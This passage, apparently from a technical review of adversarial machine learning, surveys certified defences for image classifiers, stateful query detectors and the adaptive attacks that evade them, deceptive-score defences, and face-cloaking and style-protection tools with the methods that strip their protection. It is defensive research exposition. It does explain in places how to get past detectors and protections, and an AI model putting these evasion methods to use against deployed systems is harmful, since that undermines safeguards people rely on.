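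The next large gain came from diffusion models. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) put a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier to remove the noise from each copy. DiffPure has the same components, but this defence takes thousands of votes on each image, which allows a proof. Better attacks on the purifier therefore cannot overturn the certificates.

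They also ran only one denoising step, whereas DiffPure runs many. Repeated steps produced sharper images but invented details, sometimes from the wrong class, and classifiers were more accurate on the blurrier one-step images. A single step is also much faster, which matters because each certificate requires denoising thousands of noisy copies of the image.

The one-step denoiser still makes mistakes, which may mislead a classifier that wasn't trained on them. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, adapted adversarial training to this problem. They used a gradient step to find noise that the denoiser handles especially badly, then trained the classifier on the resulting images.

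The table gives certified accuracy in percent for the three methods.

| Data | ℓ2 radius | Noise training (2019) | Diffusion denoiser (2022) | Denoiser and adversarial noise (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 49 | 71.1 | 74 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 37 | 54.3 | 64 |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 19 | 29.5 | 40 |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | 12 | 13.1 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 61 | 79.3 | 69.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 43 | 65.5 | 62.8 |
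| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 32 | 48.7 | 54.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 22 | 35.5 | 46.6 |

The 2025 ImageNet results come from only 100 test images, so each has a standard error of four or five points. The gain at radius 0.5 could be due to chance, but the gain at 3.0 is probably real. On CIFAR-10, the 2022 method does better at small radii partly because its classifier was larger and had been trained on millions of other images.

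Each figure is also for the noise level that works best at that radius, so no single classifier achieves a whole column. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) illustrates this with a diffusion-based classifier on CIFAR-10. With σ = 0.25, it certified 57% of images at radius 0.5 but none at 1.0. With σ = 1.0, it certified 19% at radius 1.0 but only 32% at 0.5.

Their solution is to choose σ separately for each image. An attacker might then try to change the choice of σ, so a second smoothed classifier makes that choice, which is certified as well. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two chances of error are added together. The resulting classifier certified 45% of images at radius 0.5 and still certified 8.8% at 1.75.

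### The cost in time and accuracy

In 2019, certifying one image with 100,000 samples took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. The diffusion model made each sample slower to process. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system processes 825 samples a second, so on a single chip one certificate takes about two minutes and the full test set of 10,000 images takes about two weeks.

Labelling an image without calculating its radius takes much less computation. Cohen and colleagues did it in 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, using 100 noisy copies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports computing certificates almost ten times faster than ordinary sampling. The method is faster because it treats the network as linear near each input, so its certificates depend on that approximation as well as on a count of votes.

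The noise also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and larger radii require more noise. Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet classifier scored 88.6% without smoothing, 82.8% with smoothing at σ = 0.25, and 60.0% at σ = 1.0.

### The limit for ℓ∞ budgets

Most of the robust accuracies in earlier sections are for ℓ∞ budgets, while smoothing certifies an ℓ2 distance. An ℓ∞ budget of ε on d values allows a change of ℓ2 length up to √d · ε, which is about 1.74 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. At about that radius, the best classifier that Sun and colleagues trained with a separate σ for each image certifies fewer than 9% of images. The leading adversarially trained network keeps about 74% accuracy under attack, but that accuracy is not proven.

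The comparison is somewhat unfair to smoothing, because its certificate also covers many changes that the ℓ∞ budget forbids. But giving up that extra coverage would not allow a larger ℓ∞ budget. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for any change longer than R, some base classifier would produce the same vote shares on the original image but a different winning label on the changed one. So the vote shares alone can't certify an ℓ∞ budget larger than R/√d.

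A standard ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so certifying a budget of 4/255 requires a radius of about 6.1, twice the largest in the table. With σ = 1.0 and 100,000 samples, the largest possible radius is 3.8, so no image could get a certificate for this budget.

Larger images allow more noise. If a picture has twice the width and height, averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so the defender can double σ and certify twice the ℓ2 radius. But √d also doubles, so the ℓ∞ budget stays the same.

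### Certificates without sampling

Bound propagation suits ℓ∞ budgets better. It starts with the range of values each pixel could take under attack, then calculates the resulting range for every unit in the network, layer by layer. In the version that *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses on CIFAR-10, an image gets a certificate only if these ranges guarantee that the correct class scores higher than every other class. The method uses no random sampling, so sampling error can't make the certificate wrong.

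The ranges can become far too wide. Suppose two units both copy a pixel that can vary from 0.4 to 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true answer is always 0, but simple interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors grow through the layers. More careful methods track some of the links between units, but in 2019 none could handle networks large enough for ImageNet.

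A related approach limits how fast the network's scores can change. If a score changes by at most K for each unit of ℓ2 distance, and "cat" leads by m in a two-class network, no change shorter than m/K can alter the label. Multiplying the limits of all the layers gives a valid K, but it is usually very large. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by building the network almost entirely from operations that preserve distances, such as rotations of the list of values, so that K is 1.

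Their networks have up to two billion weights. On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy was 81.7% at radius 0.14 and 55.8% at 0.42. Smoothing with a diffusion model reached 65.5% at the larger radius of 0.5. On ImageNet, the best certified accuracy was 22.4% at radius 1.0, less than half the figure for smoothing. Smoothing is still well ahead at these radii, but each certificate requires many thousands of network runs and has a small chance of being wrong.

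### Attacks around the certificate

An attacker who stays within the certified radius R can still stop the system from answering. Cohen and colleagues' procedure declines to give a label when the vote is close, and a change slightly shorter than R can bring the vote close to a tie. On unaltered ImageNet pictures, the procedure declined 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% of the time with 10,000.

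Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee. Each label has up to a 0.1% chance of differing from the true majority, so an attacker who submits the same image 1,000 times, with fresh noise each time, has up to a 63% chance of getting at least one label that differs. The defender can make this chance much smaller by requiring a clearer majority before answering.

The simplest way past a certificate is to make a change larger than its certified radius. Raising every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 makes the picture slightly brighter, but the ℓ2 length of that change is 5.5, far beyond any radius in the table. Ghiasi and colleagues' shadow attack, published in 2020, searches for large, smooth changes to colour and brightness that people hardly notice but that make the classifier mislabel the image with confidence, even under noise.

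The altered image can then get a large certified radius for the wrong label. The proof remains correct, because it guarantees only that images close to the altered one get the same label, not that the label is right. Someone who has only the altered image cannot tell from the radius how far the attacker moved it from the original.

Rounding in computer arithmetic can also break the guarantee. The proof assumes that pixel values and noise are exact numbers, so any noisy copy of one image could also have come from its neighbour. A computer rounds the sum of each pixel value and its noise, and the last digits may carry traces of the original value. A base classifier that reacted to those traces could vote "cat" on nearly every noisy copy of one image and "dog" on nearly every noisy copy of a neighbour inside the supposedly certified radius. A network is unlikely to learn this from ordinary training,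 but its supplier could build it in.

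## Defences that respond while the attack is under way

A black-box attacker often needs hundreds or thousands of queries to build one adversarial example, and the defender sees each one. Even with a fixed network, the defender can use the earlier queries to decide how to answer the next. This weakens the claim that evasion favours the attacker, because the attacker is no longer the only side that can adapt to the other. But defenders usually automate their responses with a rule written in advance, and an attacker can study that rule as well as the network.

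### Detectors that remember earlier queries

Some attacks use only the predicted label. HopSkipJump, for example, starts from a picture of another class and moves it towards the original until the label is about to change. It then submits many slightly different copies to find which direction keeps the wrong label, takes a step that way, and repeats. One run can produce thousands of near-duplicates, which few ordinary users would send.

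Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed storing each account's queries and looking for series of similar images. A small network turns every image into a short list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) describes a version that flags a new query if its average distance to k stored queries falls below a threshold. Ordinary detectors judge each image alone. Chen and colleagues argued that storing queries gives the defender a new advantage, but only against attacks that query the system repeatedly. An attacker who builds adversarial examples on a stand-in network sends no such series, so Chen and colleagues proposed combining the detector with a defence against such transfer attacks.

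An attacker can also spread the queries over many accounts. Blacklight, a detector from 2022, therefore compares each query with past queries from all accounts. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, cuts the image into short windows, and computes a code for each window that changes only if the rounded values change. Blacklight flags an image if too many of its codes match those of an earlier image.

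In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) adapted six existing attacks to evade detectors that reject queries too similar to earlier ones. Their method, OARS, first submits copies of an image with different amounts of random noise to find how much noise avoids rejection. The attack then spaces its queries that far apart, and draws a new query whenever the detector rejects one. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the standard attacks never succeeded against Blacklight, one of these detectors, while the adapted versions succeeded on 83–99% of images. The adapted Square Attack needed about 206 queries per image, and the adapted Boundary Attack, which uses only labels, about 2,819.

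OARS learns from the rejections, so a defender might hide them by returning a wrong label instead. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, tested Blacklight this way on CIFAR-10. OARS succeeded only 1% of the time with BAGS, a random-search attack, and 50% with HopSkipJump. They then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to tune each attack's settings using the system's answers. Success rose to 98% with BAGS and 78% with HopSkipJump, without any rejection signal. They point out that an attacker can treat a response rule that never changes as part of the environment and learn to get round it.

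A stricter threshold would catch more attacks but also flag more honest users, such as someone whose security camera sends nearly identical pictures all day. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on how often a general class of these detectors can catch attacks at a given false-alarm rate.

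### A detector that claims to resist OARS

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tried to ease this trade-off with a second test. They first showed that changing one pixel in every window by one rounding step alters all of Blacklight's codes but leaves most of the image unchanged. A Boundary Attack that did this evaded Blacklight without the long probing that OARS needs.

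Their own detector works in two phases:

1. It rounds pixel values more coarsely than Blacklight, adds secret randomness to the rounding, and collects queries that look alike.
2. Once a group has at least 15 queries, it tracks the probability of the class that the network gave the first one. If successive probabilities are correlated, it reports an attack.

The second phase works because an attacker chooses each query using earlier answers, so the probability tends to drift. With its standard settings, Blacklight flagged all 100 series of camera stills in the CIFAR-10 test and 96 of 100 in the ImageNet test. The new detector flagged none of them and caught all 100 series of attack queries in each test.

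The evidence that it resists OARS is weaker. Lee and colleagues attacked only the first phase, using 20 images from each dataset, and OARS never succeeded. But on CIFAR-10 their OARS attacks also never beat Blacklight, whereas Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 86% with HopSkipJump and 99% with Boundary Attack. Lee and colleagues' version was probably too weak on CIFAR-10 to test the defence. The ImageNet result is more informative, because the same attacks beat Blacklight on 35% and 55% of the images.

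The secret randomness also caused OARS to choose too little noise. An attacker who knew about it could repeat each probe several times and average the results, much as EOT does. To get past the second phase, the attacker could shuffle the queries so that the probability shows no trend. HopSkipJump would allow this because the slightly altered copies in each batch do not depend on one another's answers. Lee and colleagues tested neither idea, so nobody has yet shown how the complete detector performs against an attack designed for it.

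### Scores that point the wrong way

Other defences answer every query but change the scores. Score-based attacks such as Square Attack change the image, measure the correct class's lead over the runner-up, and keep the change if the lead has shrunk. They can succeed within dozens of queries, compared with thousands for label-only attacks. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, therefore proposed altering the scores slightly so that a change that shrinks the lead appears not to. The label stays the same, so accuracy on ordinary images is unchanged.

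The simplest version, AAA-linear, divides the possible leads into intervals of length τ and reverses the direction of change within each. An attacker can beat it by keeping changes that make the lead look larger. A second version, AAA-sine, mixes rising and falling stretches so that neither direction always works.

Two teams broke AAA-sine with nearly the same idea. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, called theirs the Pendulum attack. It lowers the lead until a set number of consecutive attempts fail, then raises it until that stops working too, and keeps switching. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, used a similar tactic and then designed a defence against it.

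Write the true lead as b + u, where b is the start of its interval and u is the distance into it. Dashed Line Defense shows the attacker one of two values:

- on the upper branch, b + hτ + (1 − h)u
- on the lower branch, b + hτ − hu

Here h is a constant between 0 and 1. The defence switches branches every time u crosses into a new narrow strip. The table uses Fu and colleagues' settings, τ = 6 and h = 0.3.

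| True lead | Shown by AAA-linear | Shown by Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| 4.9 | 1.1 | 5.23 |
| 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.90 |
| 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.20 |
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.50 |

An attacker who reaches a true lead of 5 sees 0.30. Every better image in the interval shows a larger number, so the attack rejects it and stays where it is. Reversing direction helps only briefly, because the upper branch then misleads the attacker.

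Fu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and up to 2,500 queries per image. They ran Square Attack with four tactics. Two of these sometimes accept a change that seems to weaken the attack. One does so with a fixed probability, and the other, simulated annealing, does so with a probability that falls over time. The table gives one network's accuracy in percent.

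| Tactic | No defence | AAA-sine | AAA-linear | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6 | 52.4 | 73.4 | 72.3 |
| Switching direction | 5.9 | 36.8 | 22.2 | 71.9 |
| Fixed chance of accepting a worse result | 36.4 | 55.8 | 70.8 | 64.8 |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1 | 55.9 | 61.9 | 60.9 |

The lowest accuracy for Dashed Line Defense under attack is 60.9%, and on two other networks the lowest figures are 66.3% and 81.4%. The attack used, simulated annealing, left 58.1% accuracy even on the network with no defence, so it is a poor attack that makes little use of the scores. The 60.9% figure is therefore weak evidence of how the defence would hold up against a better attack.

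Such an attack follows from the formula. Fu and colleagues argue that the attacker cannot tell which branch produced a score, but anyone who knows τ and h can. Within each interval, the shown lead is at least b + hτ on the upper branch and at most b + hτ on the lower. In the first table, hτ is 1.8. A shown lead of 0.30 is below 1.8, so it came from the lower branch and the true lead is (1.8 − 0.30)/0.3 = 5. A shown lead of 5.23 came from the upper branch, so the true lead is (5.23 − 1.8)/0.7 = 4.9. The attacker can recover the true lead after every query and run the standard attack, which reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 1.6%. Choosing the branch at random wouldn't help, because the attacker could still identify it from the shown lead. The defence therefore depends on keeping τ and h secret, and none of the four tactics tests it against an attacker who knows them and uses this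 method.

Fu and colleagues also proved a limit for a version with random branches. Even with unlimited queries, the standard attack succeeds with probability at most

p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋,

where p is the chance of the upper branch and ε, in this formula, is the most that one step can change the lead. With τ = 6, p = 1/2 and ε = 0.5, that is about 1 in 2,000. In the experiment, the standard attack beat the random version on 29.8% of images. Either single steps often changed the lead by much more than 0.5, or many images started with a lead below τ, a case that the theorem excludes.

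### Gradient Confusion

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, choose the false scores more carefully. For each query, their defence computes how the network's scores depend on the pixels. It then searches for probabilities that would steer the attacker as far as possible from the useful direction, while keeping the same top label and limiting the total change. An attacker can't undo this with a short formula, because the change depends on gradients that only the defender can compute.

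When Square Attack was limited to 1,000 queries per image, the defence cut its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.4% to 30.7% under an ℓ∞ budget, and from 87.8% to 4.2% under an ℓ2 budget. On an ImageNet transformer, the defence cut the ℓ∞ attack's success rate from 97.9% to 33.8%, but AAA-sine cut it further, to 26.7%.

Javeri and colleagues then tried two adaptive attacks on the same transformer, neither designed for Gradient Confusion. Averaging over ten answers succeeded on 24.0% of images. The Pendulum attack succeeded on 30.1%, compared with 40.5% against AAA-sine. The defence gives the same answer every time, so averaging ten identical answers gains nothing and uses up queries. If these tests used the same ℓ∞ budget as the main one, both adaptive attacks did worse than the ordinary Square Attack, which suggests they were poorly suited to this defence.

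The false direction was typically about 50° from the true one. A step at that angle still makes about 64% as much progress as a step in the right direction, at least while the network behaves linearly. The defence may therefore slow many attacks more than it stops them, and the limit of 1,000 queries probably matters a great deal. The defence also distorts the probabilities for honest users, on average about twice as much as AAA-sine does.

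Dashed Line Defense and Gradient Confusion both leave the predicted label unchanged, so neither affects an attack that uses only labels. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues found that HopSkipJump, a label-only attack, succeeded every time on an undefended CIFAR-10 network within 5,000 queries. An attacker who can make that many queries can ignore the scores.

### Models that update on their test inputs

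Diffusion purification also responds after the attack arrives, since it starts from the image it has just received. Other defences go further and retrain part of the network on the test inputs before labelling them. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2026) summarises a 2022 evaluation by Croce and others, in which none of the test-time defences improved on static ones under adaptive attack and all of them made classification take more computation.

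This is less surprising if the defender publishes the update rule. Let U be the rule and f the original network. The system classifies an image x by applying the updated network U(f, x) to x. If U makes no random choices, the result is a fixed function of x, so the attacker can treat the whole procedure as one larger network, run a private copy, and search for an image that fools the network after its update. The gradient may be hard to compute, as it was for DiffPure, but the defender has still committed first.

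A transductive defence waits for a batch of unlabelled test inputs and learns from them together, so its prediction for one image depends on the others. An attacker who controls only part of the batch can't predict exactly what the defence will learn, but can practise on similar images. An attacker who supplies the entire batch can simulate everything except the defender's random choices.

Goldwasser and others nevertheless proved in 2020 that waiting can help. A transductive learner that may abstain can have a low error rate on the inputs it labels and still rarely abstain on natural ones. The guarantee holds against an attacker who has unlimited computing power and may submit any input, not just a slightly altered picture.

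Abstaining matters because the training data may not determine the correct label for an unusual input. If two rules both fit the training data but disagree about a test input, the learner can decline to label it. Because the learner sees the test inputs before labelling them, it can identify which disagreements matter. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the whole procedure, because it covers every possible batch, just as a certificate covers every change within its radius.

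The theorem requires the possible classifiers to have a bounded VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings they can produce. Large neural networks can fit almost any labelling of their training images, so the guarantee is probably of little use for them. The guarantee also limits abstentions only on natural inputs, so an attacker may still be able to make the system abstain.

### Retraining after an attack

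A defender who changes the rule itself after seeing an attack does make a new move. In Hamm and Mehra's experiment with an ordinary network, each retraining countered the last attack but left the network open to the next. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues ran a similar contest between label-only attacks and a detector that stores past queries.

Their detector keeps a list of suspected hostile queries. If a new query lies within a certain radius of the latest one on the list, the system returns the second most likely label. Reinforcement learning adjusts the radius for each query. An attack succeeds if it reaches a chosen wrong class within 5,000 queries and with an ℓ2 change of at most 3, which is a generous limit for CIFAR-10. The table gives success rates in percent over 100 attempts.

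| Detector | Attack | BAGS | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard | 5 | 100 |
| Fixed radius | Standard | 0 | 7 |
| Fixed radius | Trained against this detector | 93 | 85 |
| Trained against the standard attack | Standard | 0 | 0 |
| The same detector, now fixed | Trained against this detector | 30 | 2 |
| Retrained against the new attack | The new attack, now fixed | 0 | 0 |
| Still learning | Still learning, best run for the attacker | 5 | 23 |
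| Still learning | Still learning, best run for the defender | 0 | 1 |

Whichever side learned last did better, as expected in a game where each side responds to the other, but learning also made the detector harder to beat. An attack trained against the fixed radius succeeded 85–93% of the time, compared with 2–30% for one trained against the learned detector. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most about 0.3 points. The defender doesn't always do this well, as the attacker's best run on MNIST reached 36%.

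The trained detector did worse against OARS with HopSkipJump, an attack its training had not included. The attack succeeded 50% of the time, the same rate as against Blacklight. After Tsingenopoulos and colleagues retrained the detector against OARS, the rate fell to 5%. Retraining can therefore fix a particular weakness quickly if the defender knows about it.

In practice, the defender first has to notice the attack. In the experiment, the detector was rewarded during training for each hostile query it caught, which requires knowing which queries were hostile. A company would have to work that out from its records, perhaps after the damage was done. It also has a reason to be cautious about retraining, which may introduce new faults. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues note that this is why models are usually frozen once they have passed their tests.

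Suppose the attacker needs a days to find a new attack after each patch, and the defender needs d days to notice and fix it. The system is then vulnerable for d/(a + d) of the time, which is 10% if a is 9 and d is 1, and 90% if a is 1 and d is 9. Fast patching suits a spam filter, where each missed message does a little harm, but it is much less useful where the attacker needs to succeed only once.

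A defender can attack their own system before release, as in adversarial training, rather than wait for a real attacker. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues recommend this, but it requires finding the best attack first. Their own detector, trained against a standard attack, was still vulnerable to better ones.

### A theory of defenders who answer last

Gluch and colleagues ask whether a defender who computes after seeing the input can do anything that no published model can. The attacker may submit any input, and the defender may flag inputs as suspicious. A defence succeeds if it answers most of the attacker's inputs correctly, or if it flags them at a noticeably different rate from natural inputs. An ordinary defence publishes a model and a flagging rule before the attack. An "active" defence also publishes a model, but computes its real answers after seeing the attacker's inputs.

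For generative tasks, where a question can have many valid answers, they construct a case in which the active defence is strictly stronger. Every question has a level, and a valid answer to a question at level ℓ must itself be a question at level ℓ + √ℓ or higher. Reaching a higher level takes more steps of a computation that nobody can shortcut, and each answer includes a proof that those steps were done.

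Suppose the defender's training allows a million steps, and ignore the constants in the theorem.

1. The attacker asks the published model a low-level question, then submits its answer as the next question, and so on.
2. Each valid answer climbs by the square root of the current level, so about 2,000 rounds reach level one million. Training included too little work for the model to go much further, so it must soon fail.
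3. The attacker encrypts the question on which the model failed. Half of all natural questions are encrypted too, so the defender cannot see that this one has an unusually high level.
4. An active defender continues the computation from the point that the question has reached, working on the encrypted data without decrypting it. About 1,000 further steps produce a valid answer.

Answering late takes so little computation because the attacker has already done most of the work that the defender needs. The result also depends on a limit on the published model, which is allowed far fewer than 1,000 steps of work per question. Without that limit, the defender could publish the late procedure as part of the model, and the two kinds of defence would be the same. In a second task, the late defender's advantage comes from fresh data instead of extra computing time.

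Gluch and colleagues present this as formal evidence that extra computation at the time of use can improve robustness. They add that their defender performs a separate computation with its own proof, so it does not model a network that simply reasons for longer. The proof also assumes that several advanced forms of cryptography are secure.

No such gap exists for classification. If an active defence works, the defender can publish the ordinary model with a flagging rule that secretly runs the late procedure. During training, the defender privately tosses a coin to decide whether the rule flags the inputs that the late procedure would flag or those on which the late answer differs from the model's. Each input has only one correct label, so when the two answers differ, at least one is wrong. In a generative task, two different answers may both be valid, so a difference would not show that either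 is wrong. The fixed defence needs about as much computation as the active defence uses for training and late answers combined.

For some classification tasks, responding after the attacker doesn't help the defender. Gluch and colleagues describe one built from public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can read it. A natural input contains a public key, a bit, and an encrypted copy of the same bit, and the correct label is the encrypted bit. A classifier can label natural inputs correctly by reading the unencrypted bit. The attacker encrypts a random bit and puts an unrelated bit in the unencrypted position. Without the private key, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than chance at finding the label or telling the input from a natural one, however late it responds. Image classification differs in that a person can usually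 still see the right label in the altered picture.

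## Photo-cloaking tools, where the attacker must commit first

Fawkes and LowKey are free tools that slightly alter people's photos before they are posted online, so that face-recognition systems trained on the photos will later misidentify the people in them. Fawkes came out in July 2020, and people had downloaded it 500,000 times by April 2021. LowKey followed in January 2021. Both tools poison training data, so the user is the attacker and the company training the system is the defender.

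The systems these tools target use a feature extractor, a network that turns each photo into a list of numbers called an embedding. Photos of the same person get similar embeddings, so the system can name a new face by finding the stored photo with the closest embedding. The tools' alterations, often called cloaks, are adversarial examples that move the embeddings of the user's posted photos away from those of ordinary photos of the same person. When a security camera later records the user, the closest stored photo should belong to a stranger. The tools have no access to the company's extractor, so they design cloaks on public extractors and rely on them transferring to the company's.

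### The static and dynamic games

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues start with a static game, in which each side moves once:

1. The user cloaks a set of photos and posts them under the correct name.
2. The trainer collects the cloaked photos and trains a model on them.
3. The trainer shows the model a new, unaltered photo of the user.

The user wins if the model gives the wrong name and the cloaks are small enough to escape notice.

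The dynamic game repeats these steps in rounds, and both sides can change their methods between rounds. The trainer keeps the photos from earlier rounds, so a photo posted in round 3 has to defeat the training methods used in round 3 and every later round.

A photo cloak may have to fool facial recognition systems for years, because a system trained on photos of someone aged 20 can still recognise that person at 30. If there is a 20% chance each year that a new model will defeat the cloak, the cloak has an 11% chance of lasting ten years (0.8¹⁰).

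Once trainers have a method that defeats the old cloaks, they can train on the old photos alone and ignore newer ones. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call this a retroactive defence. They argue that it rules out an arms race, because a better cloaking tool protects only new photos, which the trainer doesn't need.

Users also cannot check whether their cloaks work, because the company keeps its model private. But the company can download the cloaking tool and study it for as long as it likes.

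### Training on the cloaks

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested these ideas on FaceScrub, a collection of more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. They chose one celebrity to play the user, cloaked all of that person's training photos at the tool's strongest setting, and tested the system on other, unaltered photos of the same person. They ran each experiment 20 times with different celebrities and averaged the results.

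The tools worked well against WebFace, an ordinary extractor. WebFace misidentified users 55–77% of the time when they had cloaked their photos, compared with 8% for unprotected users.

The trainer adapted by running the tools on photos of 265 other celebrities and fine-tuning WebFace to give the cloaked and original versions of each photo the same name. Afterward, the error rate for people who used the tools was no higher than for the average user. ICLR Blogposts' *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, a commentary on the study, gives this rate as 5–8% for everyone. Because the cloaks stay fixed, the trainer's task is easier than ordinary adversarial training, in which the attack changes whenever the network does.

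The trainer can also detect cloaked photos and discard them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a detector on photos of 25 celebrities and tested it on photos of 20 others. It caught 99.8% of the cloaked photos, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were cloaked. A detector trained only on Fawkes photos also caught 99.8% of LowKey's, but one trained only on LowKey photos caught 44% of Fawkes's. Occasional false alarms do little harm, because the trainer only loses a usable photo each time.

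A tool might resist adaptive training if every user's cloak depended on a secret random key, so that the trainer could learn little from other people's cloaks. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues consider designing such a tool an open problem. Even if someone solved it, the cloaks would still have to work on later models.

Robust extractors can be slightly less accurate on ordinary photos, which might discourage companies from using them just to identify a few cloaked users. The trainer can avoid most of this loss of accuracy by running an accurate extractor first and switching to a robust one only when no stored photo is a close match. Cloaks tend to move photos away from every known face, so a user who has cloaked all their photos usually triggers the switch. Fewer than 2% of unaltered photos needed both extractors.

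The experiments were simpler than real surveillance in some ways, since the photos were already cropped and aligned and only one person at a time used a cloak. But they counted only the system's top match, whereas police might accept a list of 50 candidates. Repeating the experiments on a second collection, with 150 celebrities, gave similar results.

### Waiting for a better model

Adaptive training requires the trainer to know about the tool. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also considered an "oblivious" trainer, who knows nothing about cloaks but adopts better extractors as they appear. They tested the tools on seven extractors, including MagFace, published in March 2021, and CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI released in January 2021. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on faces.

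| Tool | Released | Extractors it fooled | Extractors it failed to fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes v0.3 | July 2020 | WebFace, which it targets | The other six |
| LowKey | January 2021 | All except CLIP | CLIP |
| Fawkes v1.0 | April 2021 | All except MagFace and CLIP | MagFace and CLIP |

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues take this as evidence that cloaks fail against future models, but they overstate how well the release dates support that conclusion. Fawkes v1.0 came out after both of the extractors that defeated it. Fawkes v0.3 failed on older extractors as well as newer ones, so its age doesn't explain the failures. LowKey fooled MagFace, which was released two months after it. The table shows that cloaks often fail on extractors they were not designed for, which is already bad for users because the trainer can choose the extractor.

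"Failed" is also a little strong for LowKey. The fine-tuned CLIP model misidentified 16% of users protected by LowKey, compared with about 8% of ordinary faces, but it still recognised LowKey's users 84% of the time.

A separate test on ImageNet gives better evidence about the effect of time. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues made adversarial examples against four models available in 2015, attacking all four together with a budget of 16/255, and tried the examples on 14 later models. A model from December 2015 scored 76% on clean images and 8% on the altered ones. One from 2020 scored 83% and 57%. The improvement was uneven. One 2019 model scored only 26% on the altered images, and even the best model was 26 points less accurate on them than on clean images. Still, adversarial examples made in 2015 became much less effective within five years, although nobody had trained the later models to resist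 them.

### Why a better tool cannot rescue old photographs

Fawkes v1.0 was designed to target an extractor called Celeb1M, and users who cloak all their photos with v1.0 go unrecognised by it. Many people had already posted photos cloaked with v0.3, which has little effect on Celeb1M, so Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cloaked half of each user's photos with each version. The error rate fell from 100% to 6%.

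Most of this drop occurs because the system labels a new photo with the name of its closest match. Suppose a new photo of a user lies at a distance of 1.4 from her v1.0 photos, 1.1 from the nearest stranger and 0.6 from her v0.3 photos. If she had used only v1.0, the system would give her the stranger's name. With both versions in use, the closest match is one of her v0.3 photos, so the system identifies her. Adding well-cloaked photos therefore does nothing to hide the badly cloaked ones.

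In another test, a single unaltered photo among a user's cloaked ones also greatly reduced the protection. Most people had unaltered photos online before Fawkes existed, and others may post pictures of them at any time. Even a cloak that fooled every future model would fail against a trainer who used only photos from before 2020. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people who want protection from face recognition should seek it through legislation.

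### Glaze and style mimicry

The same dispute arose over tools for artists. Someone can copy an illustrator's style by fine-tuning an image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, on a few of the illustrator's pictures. Glaze, released in March 2023, makes small changes to a picture so that the generator treats it as having a different style. A generator fine-tuned on altered charcoal portraits, for example, might learn the style of an abstract painting instead.

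*Glaze* (2023) acknowledged that forgers could still use an artist's older, unprotected pictures and that such a tool was inherently hard to future-proof. IMPRESS, an early method for removing Glaze's changes, appeared later that year. Glaze's developers disputed its results in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023), partly because IMPRESS worked poorly on artists who were not well represented in the generator's training data.

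Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They chose five historical and five contemporary artists, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 18 protected pictures by each, and generated images for ten prompts. Five people then compared each image with one from a generator trained on unprotected pictures by the same artist. They would prefer the image from the generator trained on protected pictures 50% of the time if protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

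Hönig and colleagues found that Glaze lost much of its effect even when no one tried to remove it. When they used a standard fine-tuning program instead of the one in Glaze's original tests, viewers preferred the forgery 30% of the time, while the original tests imply at most 10%. The programs differed mainly in software library, model and settings, which an artist can't control.

The best way to remove the protection was "noisy upscaling". The forger adds random noise to the picture, then runs it through a diffusion model built to enlarge noisy images, which also removes the noise. The idea is much the same as DiffPure's, but the purpose is to make protected pictures usable for training. With this method, the median artist's rate was at least 40% for all three tools. It worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%), so the objection to IMPRESS does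 not apply to it.

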